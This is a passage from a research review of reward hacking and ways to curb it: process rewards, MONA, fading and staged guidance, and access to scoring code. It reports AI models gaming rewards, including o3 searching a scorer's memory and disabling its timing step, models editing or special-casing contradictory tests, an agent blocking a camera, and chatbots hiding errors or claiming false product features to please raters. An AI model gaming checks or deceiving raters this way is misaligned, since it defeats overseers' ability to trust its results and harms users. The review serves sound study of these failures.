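Their experiments are still encouraging. With an ordinary process reward model trained on the same data, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the language model filled its solutions with repeated text. CRM showed no such decline. Averaged over the six maths tests in the paper, training without a verifier gave these results:

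- 48.5% with CRM
- 42.2% with PURE
- 36.9% with the ordinary process reward model

Training on verified answers alone gave 43.7%, and adding verified answers to CRM raised its average only to 49.7%. Part of CRM's lead came from one 30-problem competition, where it scored 43.3% alone and 33.3% with verified answers added. This swing shows how noisy small tests are, but CRM still leads the other verifier-free methods when that competition is excluded.

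CRM's formula allows the exploit that ended the PURE runs. The highest possible total is zero, and a one-line reply that the reward model doesn't mark as wrong would earn almost that. Zhang and colleagues report no such collapse. Their reward model may have learned to mark such replies as wrong, or training may have ended before the language model found them.

### What can perfect step scores achieve?

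A 2025 theoretical paper by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie helps to separate the benefits of step scores from the errors of learned scorers. Its first result is that learning from outcome rewards requires at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from process rewards, provided the data cover the situations that good policies would meet. That can still be a lot of extra data for a long solution, and the result does not cover computing time. However, it suggests that outcome rewards contain more information about individual steps than people often assume.

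The second result concerns the advantage function, which measures how much a step raises or lowers the expected outcome reward if some fixed reference policy takes all the later steps. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward. To see why, call the reference policy μ and the policy in training π. The advantages that π collects over a whole solution add up, on average, to

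J(π) − J(μ)

where J is expected outcome reward. Training doesn't change μ, so the policy with the highest total advantage is also the policy with the highest outcome reward.

Exact step scores of this kind, like a potential-based term, neither add exploits to the outcome reward nor remove existing ones. If a coding agent is rewarded when a test passes, rewriting the test has a large positive advantage. So does a lucky guess, because it raises the chance of a right answer as much as sound reasoning would. Step scores can avoid rewarding bad reasoning only if they contain information that the outcome reward lacks, such as a human judgement that the step is invalid.

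Human step labels are expensive, so many developers instead label a step by letting a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Because these labels estimate the outcome reward, they are a poor defence against gaming it, though they may speed up learning.

### Using step scores only when the verifier is silent

In maths, a verifier that compares the final answer with a known one is fairly hard to game, but it gives no guidance on problems that the model never solves. A common training method samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the verifier. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that all of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's sampled answers failed on 46% of the questions in a standard maths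 collection, and on 40% after the model had trained on the collection once.

Their method, VeriGate, uses step scores only for those questions. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the verifier alone determines the reward. They tested this gate with two kinds of step reward. One multiplied all the step scores into a single number. The other, their own, gave each step credit for its score and all later scores, compared with the group average. The figures are averages over the paper's six maths tests for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

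| Reward | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The verifier alone scored 24.8%. The gate improved results for both rewards, and the product of step scores did very badly without it, so most of the benefit came from limiting when the step scores counted. With a seven-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6%, compared with 42.0% for the verifier alone. The paper's abstract reports improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two models, but these are relative gains, and the improvements in percentage points are 3.0 and 1.6.

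Agrawal and colleagues also tested for gaming directly by scoring answers with a second process reward model not used in training. The model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 on the training scorer but only 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The first model's sharp drop is a clear sign that it had learned the peculiarities of its own scorer. The results are weaker evidence that VeriGate improved reasoning, because both models answered correctly less than 2% of the time in this comparison.

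The researchers proved that under VeriGate, a model gains nothing by raising the credit of every step in a group by the same amount or factor. But padding can still help, because it raises the credit of some answers relative to others. Suppose all the answers to a question fail, and every step scores 0.9. Before the average is subtracted, the first step of a ten-step answer gets a credit of 9, and the first step of a five-step answer gets 4.5. The longer answer gets more credit, as it did with a simple sum. The gate limits this problem because the step scores stop counting for that question once one of the sampled answers is right.

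### Approval in place of later rewards

Under all of these methods, any reward at the end of a task still reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, including steps that set up an exploit. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps. Each step instead earns its immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the step is likely to be later on.

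One experiment in the MONA paper gave a language model a programming task in two steps. The model first wrote tests, then wrote a program, and received a reward if the program passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, so passing them no longer showed that the program worked. Under MONA, the reward for the tests came only from the overseer's approval, so the model had no reason to make them easy to pass later.

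Adding approval to ordinary training may not be enough. Suppose a program passes trivial tests every time and thorough tests 60% of the time, and the overseer gives trivial tests an approval score of 0.2 and thorough tests 0.5.

| Tests | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary training plus approval | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Thorough | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

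The overseer prefers thorough tests in both cases, but in ordinary training the later reward outweighs that preference. Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA prevented such exploits using only information that ordinary training also had. The protection therefore came from cutting off the later reward, and the approval was meant to keep the model useful.

The MONA paper also used a gridworld in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole while a camera watches. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees one there. Since each box earns a reward, the agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing other boxes into the hole unseen. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this. The agent trained with MONA put only one box in the hole, as intended, because blocking the camera earned no reward by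 itself and the overseer did not approve of it.

MONA changes which behaviour scores best, so its protection doesn't depend on a head start that further training could erase. But it only protects against exploits that take several steps. A coding agent that can rewrite a test and collect the reward in a single step will still do so, and an agent can still learn to impress the overseer. MONA also rules out good plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't recognise as useful. The overseer's judgement must also stay independent of the results. If the overseer learned to approve whatever had led to high rewards, it would soon approve of trivial tests.

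## Does it help to introduce or withdraw guidance in stages?

Cheng and colleagues' maths model improved a good deal on step scores before it began answering problems with "Thank you". If guidance helps early in training but leads to gaming later, a designer can use it early and then withdraw it. A designer can also add extra reward terms only once the learner has mastered the task, or time changes to the reward according to the learner's progress. These schedules guard against different failures, but none fixes a flaw in the original reward.

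### What a schedule can change

Under a fading schedule, the training reward at update u is

R + λ(u)F, with λ(u) falling to 0

where R is the proxy reward, F is the guidance and λ(u) is its weight. While the weight is positive, the learner can profit from gaming the guidance. Once the weight reaches zero that incentive is gone, but the learner is back with the original reward and all its loopholes.

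A learner that can cheat for an immediate reward of 1 or work honestly for a discounted return of 0.81 does better by cheating. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for the first honest step, honest work earns 1.11 and becomes the better policy. If the designer then withdraws the bonus gradually, cheating becomes better again once the bonus drops below 0.19. When the bonus shrinks at a constant rate, this happens just over a third of the way through the withdrawal.

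Any lasting benefit must then come from the policy the learner acquired while the bonus was active. Like the head start from a potential-based bonus, that benefit lasts only if the learner almost never finds the exploit. A language model may meet that condition. If it attempts the exploit once in 100,000 answers, and training continues for 50 updates with 128 answers each, the chance that the exploit appears at all is about 6%. The starting policy can also make gaming more likely. In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzles, a few gamed examples before reinforcement learning led to widespread cheating.

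Fading out a potential-based bonus has less effect than fading out other bonuses, because it never alters which policy scores best, even if its potential changes during training. Fading it out only ends its influence on what the learner explores.

A task-first schedule runs the other way. The learner begins with the reward for the task alone, and the designer then phases in the extra terms:

(1 − w)R_task + wR_extra, with w rising from 0 to a target value

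Adding reward terms in stages works well for those that an agent could satisfy early in training by doing nothing, such as a penalty for jerky movement. But the added terms stay in the reward until training ends, so any exploit they contain remains available.

Either weight can also change with the learner's progress instead of on a fixed schedule. For example, a designer might raise w a little whenever some measurement m of the learner's skill reaches a threshold τ. The designer then doesn't have to guess how long each stage should last. But m is another proxy, and a learner may reach τ without having the skill that m is meant to measure.

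### Fading step scores in video editing

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested fading on a nine-billion-parameter language model that edits film trailers. The model has up to 100 turns per task, and in each turn it can inspect clips, measure sound or run editing commands. The four types of task were choosing shots, putting them in order, trimming them, and finishing the sound and transitions. The model trained on 716 tasks from 43 films, and the final test used 81 tasks from six other films.

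The outcome reward depended on the finished edit. For choosing and ordering shots, a program compared the result with the released trailer. For trimming, the reward combined a program's score with an evaluation by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For sound and transitions, it came from Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. A missing or invalid edit received zero reward.

The process reward came from another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which marked each turn −1, 0 or 1 three times, and the researchers averaged the marks. A turn could earn 1 for finding new relevant information, making a verified correction or making a substantive edit. Routine file operations earned 0. The training program then gave each turn the credit

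A + λP

where A compares the outcome reward of the whole attempt with that of other attempts at the same task, and P compares the turn's process score with the scores for the same turn number in those attempts. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average.

One model trained with λ = 0, so that only the outcome counted, and another with λ fixed at 0.5. For a third, λ stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then followed the curve

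λ(u) = 0.5[1 − (u − 20)/10]³

until it reached zero at update 30. The cube makes the weight fall quickly at first. By update 25, halfway through the fade, it was down to 0.0625. All runs ended at update 50.

Under the distinction drawn earlier, the model trained with the fixed weight gamed the guidance. Its process reward kept rising, but its outcome reward fell after update 30. Over the last ten updates, its outcome reward averaged 0.257, compared with 0.356 for the model trained on outcomes alone and 0.394 for the model with the fading weight. On the test films, the fixed-weight model made 166 tool calls per attempt, about three times as many as the outcome-only model. It kept gathering evidence and often reached its limit on turns or text before delivering an edit.

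| Training reward | Choosing shots | Ordering shots | Trimming shots | Sound and transitions | Attempts that ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.3% |
| With fixed process weight | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 44.1% |
| With fading process weight | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 6.2% |

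At choosing shots, the fixed-weight model did no better than a rule that simply selects every candidate, which would score 0.478.

Zhao and colleagues think that inspecting and reasoning helped the model early on, but that it later overused them. The marking rules may have contributed, because looking at one more clip could earn a point, while saving a list of chosen shots might earn nothing.

Measuring scores in standard deviations may also have kept the process scores influential. Suppose eight attempts at a task each get three marks for some turn, and all 24 marks are 1 except for a single 0. The attempt with the 0 scores 0.67 for the turn and the others score 1, which puts it about 2.5 standard deviations below the average. At a weight of 0.5, that attempt's turn loses 1.24 in credit, more than the outcome term typically contributes. Process scores that have become almost uniform can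 therefore still influence the model substantially, unless the designer lowers the weight.

Fading the weight prevented most of the damage. On the first three task types, the average score was 0.568, against 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. On sound and transitions, the model gained 0.141 over the untrained model, against 0.050 for training on outcomes alone. The sound and transition tasks were the longest, taking the untrained model 87 turns on average, against 15 to 22 for the others. They also mixed good and bad turns more. The process judge marked 17% of the untrained model's turns as helpful and 36% as harmful. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, whether it helped or hurt.

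The researchers ran training once for each reward, always with the same random seed. They tested every final model four times, which averages out randomness in testing but not in training, and they give no confidence intervals. A difference of 0.009 is too small to interpret on this basis. The gap on sound and transitions is much larger, but it also rests on single training runs and 26 test tasks.

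The comparison between the fixed and fading weights is stronger. The fading run started from the fixed-weight run's saved model at update 20, so the two runs share the same history up to that point. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why 44% of attempts ran out of budget in one run and 6% in the other.

However, the researchers chose the period from update 20 to 30 after seeing when the fixed-weight run went wrong, which a designer with a new task wouldn't know in advance. They also didn't try a smaller constant weight, so the benefit might come from less guidance overall rather than from the timing.

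The model kept some of what it had learned from the process reward, both good and bad. Twenty updates after that reward was removed, it still looked at about 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the outcome-only model. But it also still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only model and ran out of budget about twenty times as often.

The study compared process and outcome rewards to measure gaming of the guidance, but it didn't measure gaming of the outcome reward. Fading helped most on sound and transitions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied both the training reward and the final test score, so a model that had learned to game Gemini's scoring would have improved on both. Fading made little difference on the two task types scored by a program instead of a judge. Ratings by human editors could show how much of the gain on sound and transitions was real.

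### When dense guidance doesn't need to fade

The harm in video editing arose because the model could collect process rewards without finishing the task. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, used guidance that is harder to collect in this way. They trained language models to plan trips with tools for finding flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan passes if it satisfies all the user's explicit requirements and a set of common-sense rules, for instance that two journeys can't overlap. The reward came only at the end:

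r = S(λ₁c + λ₂h + λ₃C + λ₄H + λ₅P)

Here c is the share of common-sense rules that the plan satisfies, and h is the share of the user's requirements that it satisfies. C, H, P and S are each 0 or 1. C is 1 if the plan satisfies every common-sense rule, H is 1 if it satisfies every requirement, and P is 1 if it does both. S is 1 only if the plan is in the correct format, so an unfinished plan earns nothing.

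The schedule removed the partial credit in two steps. At first, all five weights were 1. Then λ₁ and λ₂ dropped to 0, which left rewards only for satisfying a whole category or everything. In the last stage, only λ₅ remained. For comparison, other runs used one of the three rewards throughout. The table gives the share of test plans that passed after 500 training steps, averaged over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

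| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit throughout | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
| Category rewards throughout | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Full success only | 0.0% | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| All three in sequence | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

The smaller model needed the partial credit, because all five of its runs collapsed when only full success counted. But keeping the credit throughout gave a higher average than removing it in stages. The staged run offered partial credit for only 100 of its 500 steps, so perhaps the credit ended too soon. For the larger model, staging had the highest average, but the intervals overlap so much that Zhu and colleagues report no significant benefit.

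With partial credit throughout, the smaller model kept improving in longer runs of up to 3,000 steps and peaked at a pass rate of 56.4%. The researchers measured task performance and did not count gamed plans. Still, a model that gamed the partial credit should have collected more of it while passing less often, but they report that all the components rose together over training. Guidance seems to need withdrawing less when it comes from the same rules that define success and is given only for a finished plan than when it comes from a judge's opinion of every turn.

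They also argue that all these weightings have the same best policy. This is true for a model that can find a perfect plan for every request, which earns the maximum under any of the weightings, but it may not hold for a less capable model. Suppose one policy always satisfies 90% of the common-sense rules and 80% of the requirements but never completes either category. With all weights at 1, it averages 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Another policy produces a perfect plan 30% of the time and an unreadable one otherwise, so it averages 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Partial credit favours the first policy, even though it never passes. Removing the partial credit later could correct the ranking here.

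### Learning the task before the extra terms

Robots have a different problem when the full reward applies from the start. Engineers want a robot arm to do its job while moving smoothly and saving energy, but the arm can score well on smoothness by not moving at all. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, therefore trained robots on the task alone and then phased in the other terms.

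An example with invented numbers shows when this can work. A robot arm earns a task reward of 1 for moving a cube, and every attempt incurs a penalty of 0.6 for effort and jerk, whether or not it succeeds. Staying still earns nothing. If the penalty has weight w and the task reward has weight 1 − w, a successful attempt earns (1 − w) − 0.6w.

| Weight on extra terms | Beginner, succeeds 1 time in 10 | Expert, always succeeds | Staying still |
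|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.43 | −0.20 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.5, moving the cube is the best policy, but an untrained agent scores worse when it tries, so it learns to keep still. If it first trains with a weight of 0, it has an incentive to practise, and once it is skilled it will keep moving the cube after the weight rises to 0.5. At 0.75, staying still scores best even for a skilled agent, so the benefit of training at 0 first probably won't last.

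The experiments fit this pattern. On four tasks for a simulated robot arm, staging raised the average success rate from 62.1% to 97.6% when the extra terms had a weight of 0.25. At a weight of 0.75, success was close to zero with or without staging. Staging also raised the average success rate from 52.4% to 65.8% for a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, and the average task reward from 0.419 to 0.594 on 12 standard control tasks. All these comparisons used three random seeds per setting and two learning algorithms.

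The timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough. Switching after 250,000 of two million steps gave worse results than switching later, but better results than using the full reward from the start. How quickly the extra terms were added made almost no difference.

Freitag and colleagues conclude that staging avoids reward hacking, by which they mean satisfying the easy reward terms without doing the task. They infer this from success rates and task rewards, and didn't count robots that stood still to collect the extra terms. A robot that never learns the task also has a low success rate, so the results don't distinguish gaming from a failure to learn. Better exploration in the first stage would explain the improvement in either case.

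They also found a case where the second stage undid the first. In the navigation task, they initially designed the reward so that a higher weight on the extra terms lowered the reward for reaching the goal. Pursuing only the extra terms then became the better policy, and learning suffered for one of the two algorithms. They fixed this by keeping the goal reward at full strength throughout, which changed what the final reward favoured without changing the schedule.

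Their method also keeps the rewards in the replay buffer up to date by storing the task reward and the extra terms separately and recombining them with the current weight each time they are used. When the researchers instead deleted the old experience at the switch, training became less stable, although this test used only two seeds.

### Fading advice about actions

A designer can also guide the main player without adding shaping terms to its reward, then gradually withdraw that guidance. In 2020, Huang and Ontañón proposed action guidance for games in which rewards are rare. They trained an auxiliary player on a reward with shaping terms and a main player on the game's reward alone. The main player mostly makes the moves that the auxiliary player suggests at first, then chooses more of its own over time.

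The main player thus sees the kinds of situation that lead to success, but it never receives reward from the shaping terms. If the auxiliary player learns to game those terms, the main player may waste time on the resulting moves, but has no incentive to keep making them. In a simplified strategy game, Huang and Ontañón found that the main player learned to pursue the real objective and kept most of the learning speed that shaping provides. They compared players by the sparse reward, which they took to be the true objective, so their results cover task performance and gaming of the shaping terms, but not what would happen if the sparse reward itself had a loophole.

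PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping), the method of Behboudian and colleagues that biases actions towards advice, works on the same principle. In a simple form, the learner picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

where Q is its estimate of the original return, A scores how well the action fits the advice, and ξ shrinks to zero. This differs from fading a bonus in one practical respect. A learner that has trained on a bonus has built the bonus into its estimates of return and must unlearn it afterwards. Under PIES, the estimates of return never contain the advice, so there is nothing to unlearn.

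Behboudian and colleagues measured how well the learners performed their tasks and did not test a flawed original reward. With such a flaw, the ability to recover from misleading advice would work against the designer, because good advice could not permanently suppress a profitable exploit either. In the cheat-or-work example, the estimates settle at 1 for cheating and 0.81 for honest work. If the advice adds 0.5 to honest work, the learner prefers it until ξ falls below 0.38, and then prefers to cheat.

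### When the learner's progress sets the pace

A schedule that depends on the learner's progress needs a way to measure it. Freitag and colleagues tried three. The first added the extra terms once the task reward reached a fixed level, and the second once the learner's training loss had stayed below a set value for a while. On a task with a simulated fish, neither condition was met, so the extra terms were never added. The third, which they used for their main results, added the terms once the task reward had stopped improving and was at least 1.5 times what random actions earned. This needs less tuning, but a learner that had settled on an exploit in the task reward would meet the condition as easily as one that had learned the task.

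Some methods adjust the weights continuously. Linji Wang and colleagues used a teacher program to raise or lower a robot's extra rewards throughout training, with the aim of improving its main objective. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) reports task performance in navigation and off-road driving, but not gaming. Because the program adjusts the extra rewards to improve the main objective, it shares BARFI's weakness when that objective has a loophole.

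*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a schedule that advanced although the learner hadn't acquired the skill. A simulated humanoid robot was supposed to lift one leg by following a prescribed motion, which grew larger whenever the robot's tracking error, averaged over the joints and the duration of the movement, was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). The robot kept both feet on the ground and its hip missed the target by 59 degrees, but the average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians (about 4 degrees), so the schedule advanced.

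The average hid the failure because most joints had little to do. With ten joints, a miss of 59 degrees (1.03 radians) by one of them during 30% of the movement adds only

1.03 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.03 radians

to the average. For that joint alone to fail the test, it would have to miss by more than 8 radians, which is over a full turn and physically impossible. A second test, that the robot must not fall, didn't help, since a robot with both feet on the ground is unlikely to fall.

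The schedule raised the difficulty seven times, at almost the fastest rate its settings allowed, and never held the robot back. Bora points out that a test everyone passes gives no information about skill, and recommends recording how often a schedule blocks an advance, which is easy and would have exposed the problem early. The proposed replacement test uses the largest error among the joints that matter and also requires the lifted foot to carry almost no weight.

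This is direct evidence of a learner passing a test without the skill, because Bora replayed the policy without random exploration and checked whether the foot had left the ground. But it doesn't show that a better test would have produced the skill. The prescribed motion was impossible, with the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. None of seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration made the robot lift its leg. A stricter test would only have stopped the schedule and shown that something was wrong. The study also followed a single robot policy in simulation, with one random seed.

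The same project also wrongly treated the schedule as separate from the learner, so saved copies of the policy didn't include the current level of difficulty. When training resumed for a new stage, the walking speed fell from 1.7 metres per second to 1.0, and the schedule didn't raise it again for 2,000 iterations. A policy can lose a skill during such a gap because nothing in training maintains it. In a study of gaming, an unnoticed reset would also make the stages hard to compare, since the task would no longer be the same in each.

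In the video-editing runs, a rule that withdrew the guidance once the process reward levelled off would have acted too late, because that reward was still rising as the edits got worse. A rule based on the outcome reward could have triggered soon after update 30. It would have caught the gaming of the guidance, but gaming of the outcome reward itself would have looked like progress.

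## Do richer observations make a learner more honest or better at gaming?

A designer can also change the information available during training without changing the reward or its schedule. The information can go to the learner, such as an error message, or to the evaluator, the person or program that scores the learner's behaviour. Giving the evaluator more information usually makes it harder to fool, but the learner can use any extra information it receives for honest work or for gaming.

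### Information about the task and about the scoring

Extra observations can't lower the best proxy return a learner can get, because it can always ignore them, but they can lower the true return. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 0.8 for delivering dirt to the bin. Hiding the dirt under a rug earns 1 if nobody looks there and 0 if an inspector does, which happens on half of days. A robot that can't predict inspections averages 0.5 by hiding dirt, so it does better by delivering it. With a sensor that reveals the inspector's plans, it can hide dirt on days without an inspection and deliver it on the others. Its proxy return rises to 0.9, and it games its reward half the time.

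A camera that shows where the dirt is could have the opposite effect. If a robot without the camera spends so long searching that delivery earns only 0.4, hiding dirt earns more. With the camera, delivery earns 0.8, which is more than hiding earns. In this example, information about the task favours honest work and information about the scoring favours gaming, which supports Amodei and colleagues' suggestion to hide scoring information from the learner. The two are often hard to separate in practice. For example, a failed unit test can show a coding agent both what is wrong with its program and what the test checks.

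### Four simulations with flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable learners game flawed rewards more. They used four simulations: self-driving cars among human drivers, restrictions during a COVID epidemic, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these simulations. Some included the right considerations with the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. They then varied the size of the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

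| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
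| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, a car had to join a highway from an on-ramp, and the proxy reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed went up, but so did average journey time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

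The diabetes case is less clearly gaming. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues defined the true reward as the cost to a patient with little money, but a patient who cared more about safety than cost would prefer the larger networks' treatment.

In most cases the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated even for the trained policies, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have had little warning.

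Pan and colleagues tested three other abilities, each in a single simulation. In *Riverraid*, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The table lists that proxy as harmless, presumably because the table reflects changes in network size. In the traffic simulation, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

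An experiment in the epidemic simulation varied the quality of the policy's observations. Each day the policy tightened, relaxed or kept the current restrictions, and it saw test results but not the true number of infections. More random testing therefore gave it better data. The proxy reward counted infections and the severity of restrictions, and the true reward also counted political cost. As testing increased, the proxy reward stayed similar and the true reward fell slightly.

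The proxy reward hardly changed, so a difference in learning speed is unlikely to explain the result. Larger networks in the same simulation imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of an outbreak, which kept infections low but would have been unpopular. A more plausible explanation is that better data made such early action easier. However, the effect was small and comes from one simulation with one proxy. The data also did not measure political cost, the one thing missing from the proxy, so the result is weak evidence about richer observations in general.

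### When models can see how they are scored

Later evidence comes mostly from language models that have already been trained, tested with and without access to the scoring code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where the model could read the entire scoring function, gaming was more than 43 times as common, or about 30% of runs. In one example, o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor, but it wrote one that searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer and disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure time.

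METR suggests that seeing the scoring function made it easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to bypassing it. METR also notes that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder and that they used different supporting software, either of which could have contributed to the difference. The detection methods also differed. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores, and then every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found gaming. On HCAST, a language model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. We therefore can't attribute the factor of 43 only to the model seeing the scoring function.

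A cleaner comparison keeps the tasks the same and changes the model's access to the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions, so any solution that passed had to be a cheat. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks based on real software projects. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero across the models, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access restored performance on the original tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but it didn't stop other tricks, such as writing a program that recognises a test and returns the expected answer.

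The near-zero rate is partly an artifact of the measure, because a model can hardly match a wrong answer it was never shown, whatever its tendency to cheat. Hiding the tests may therefore prevent cheating without reducing that tendency. This could still help during training, since an exploit that never earns reward is never reinforced. Khalifa and colleagues avoid a related measurement problem by counting gaming only among solutions that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed every test would have a gaming rate of zero.

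Visible tests also contain information that honest programmers need. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared coding agents that could see the tests for earlier features with agents that couldn't. Seeing the tests helped the agents avoid breaking working features and showed them names and conventions that later requests assumed. These are effects on task success, not on gaming.

Zhong and colleagues also let models submit up to ten solutions, with feedback on failed tests after each one. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average success rate on unaltered tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on altered ones from 33% to 38%. The models received both more information and more attempts, so either could explain the rise. Giving models a way to stop and ask for human help reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less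 effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Telling models what the designers want has had mixed effects. On a set of shorter programming problems, replacing loose instructions with strict ones reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Yet when METR added a request not to cheat to one of its tasks, o3 still planned to game the score in most of its 20 attempts. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time, so a lack of information about the goal didn't cause the gaming there.

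### Judging from appearances

Many language models are trained with a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the learner sees everything but the raters see only part.

In their model, a rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and prefers the attempt that seems better on average under that belief. Training then raises the apparent return, J_obs, instead of the true return J. The two are related by

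J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the learner's attempts, and E⁻ is the average amount by which the rater underestimates them.

Suppose the policy that looks best to the rater is not the best policy. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. The rater either overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less. In the second case, the policy gives up some true reward to look better, which they call overjustification. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observations and that training has unlimited comparisons.

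One of their examples is an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log, and that can redirect error messages to keep them out of the log. To illustrate with invented numbers, a failed installation is worth −2 if the error is visible and −3 if it is hidden, because the user then can't fix it. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid an error. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden error, they value the empty log at 0.2 × (−3) = −0.6. Training therefore favours hiding the error over showing it, even though a hidden error is the worst outcome. Showing the error scores better only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden error above two-thirds.

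Suspicion can cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a sceptical rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to prove it did the work by printing a long log that the user would rather not see.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the ratings by accounting for what the rater could see and believe. In small experiments with a simulated rater, the correction found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attribute one of the successes to luck. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so even unlimited ratings can't reveal how much the user dislikes hidden errors. The correction also requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which a designer seldom does. Where possible, showing the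 rater more seems simpler.

### Letting raters see the consequences

Raters can't see some consequences of an answer because they haven't happened yet. A customer may be delighted with a shopping assistant's advice, then discover a week later that the television lacks the promised resolution. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the customer does next and how it turns out, and the rater gives a score only after seeing that result.

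In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers who had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. Only the chatbot could see all the product details. The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

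A 70-billion-parameter language model acted as customer, simulator and rater, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task. When the rater judged the conversation alone, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. Its satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. When the rater saw whether the purchase met the requirement, the rating was 0.41, but true utility reached 0.18. Slower learning can't explain the difference, because utility rose during training when the rater saw the outcome and fell when it didn't.

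Liang and colleagues then tested an eight-billion-parameter version of each chatbot on 200 people, with half using each one. Participants rated the advice immediately and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
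| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

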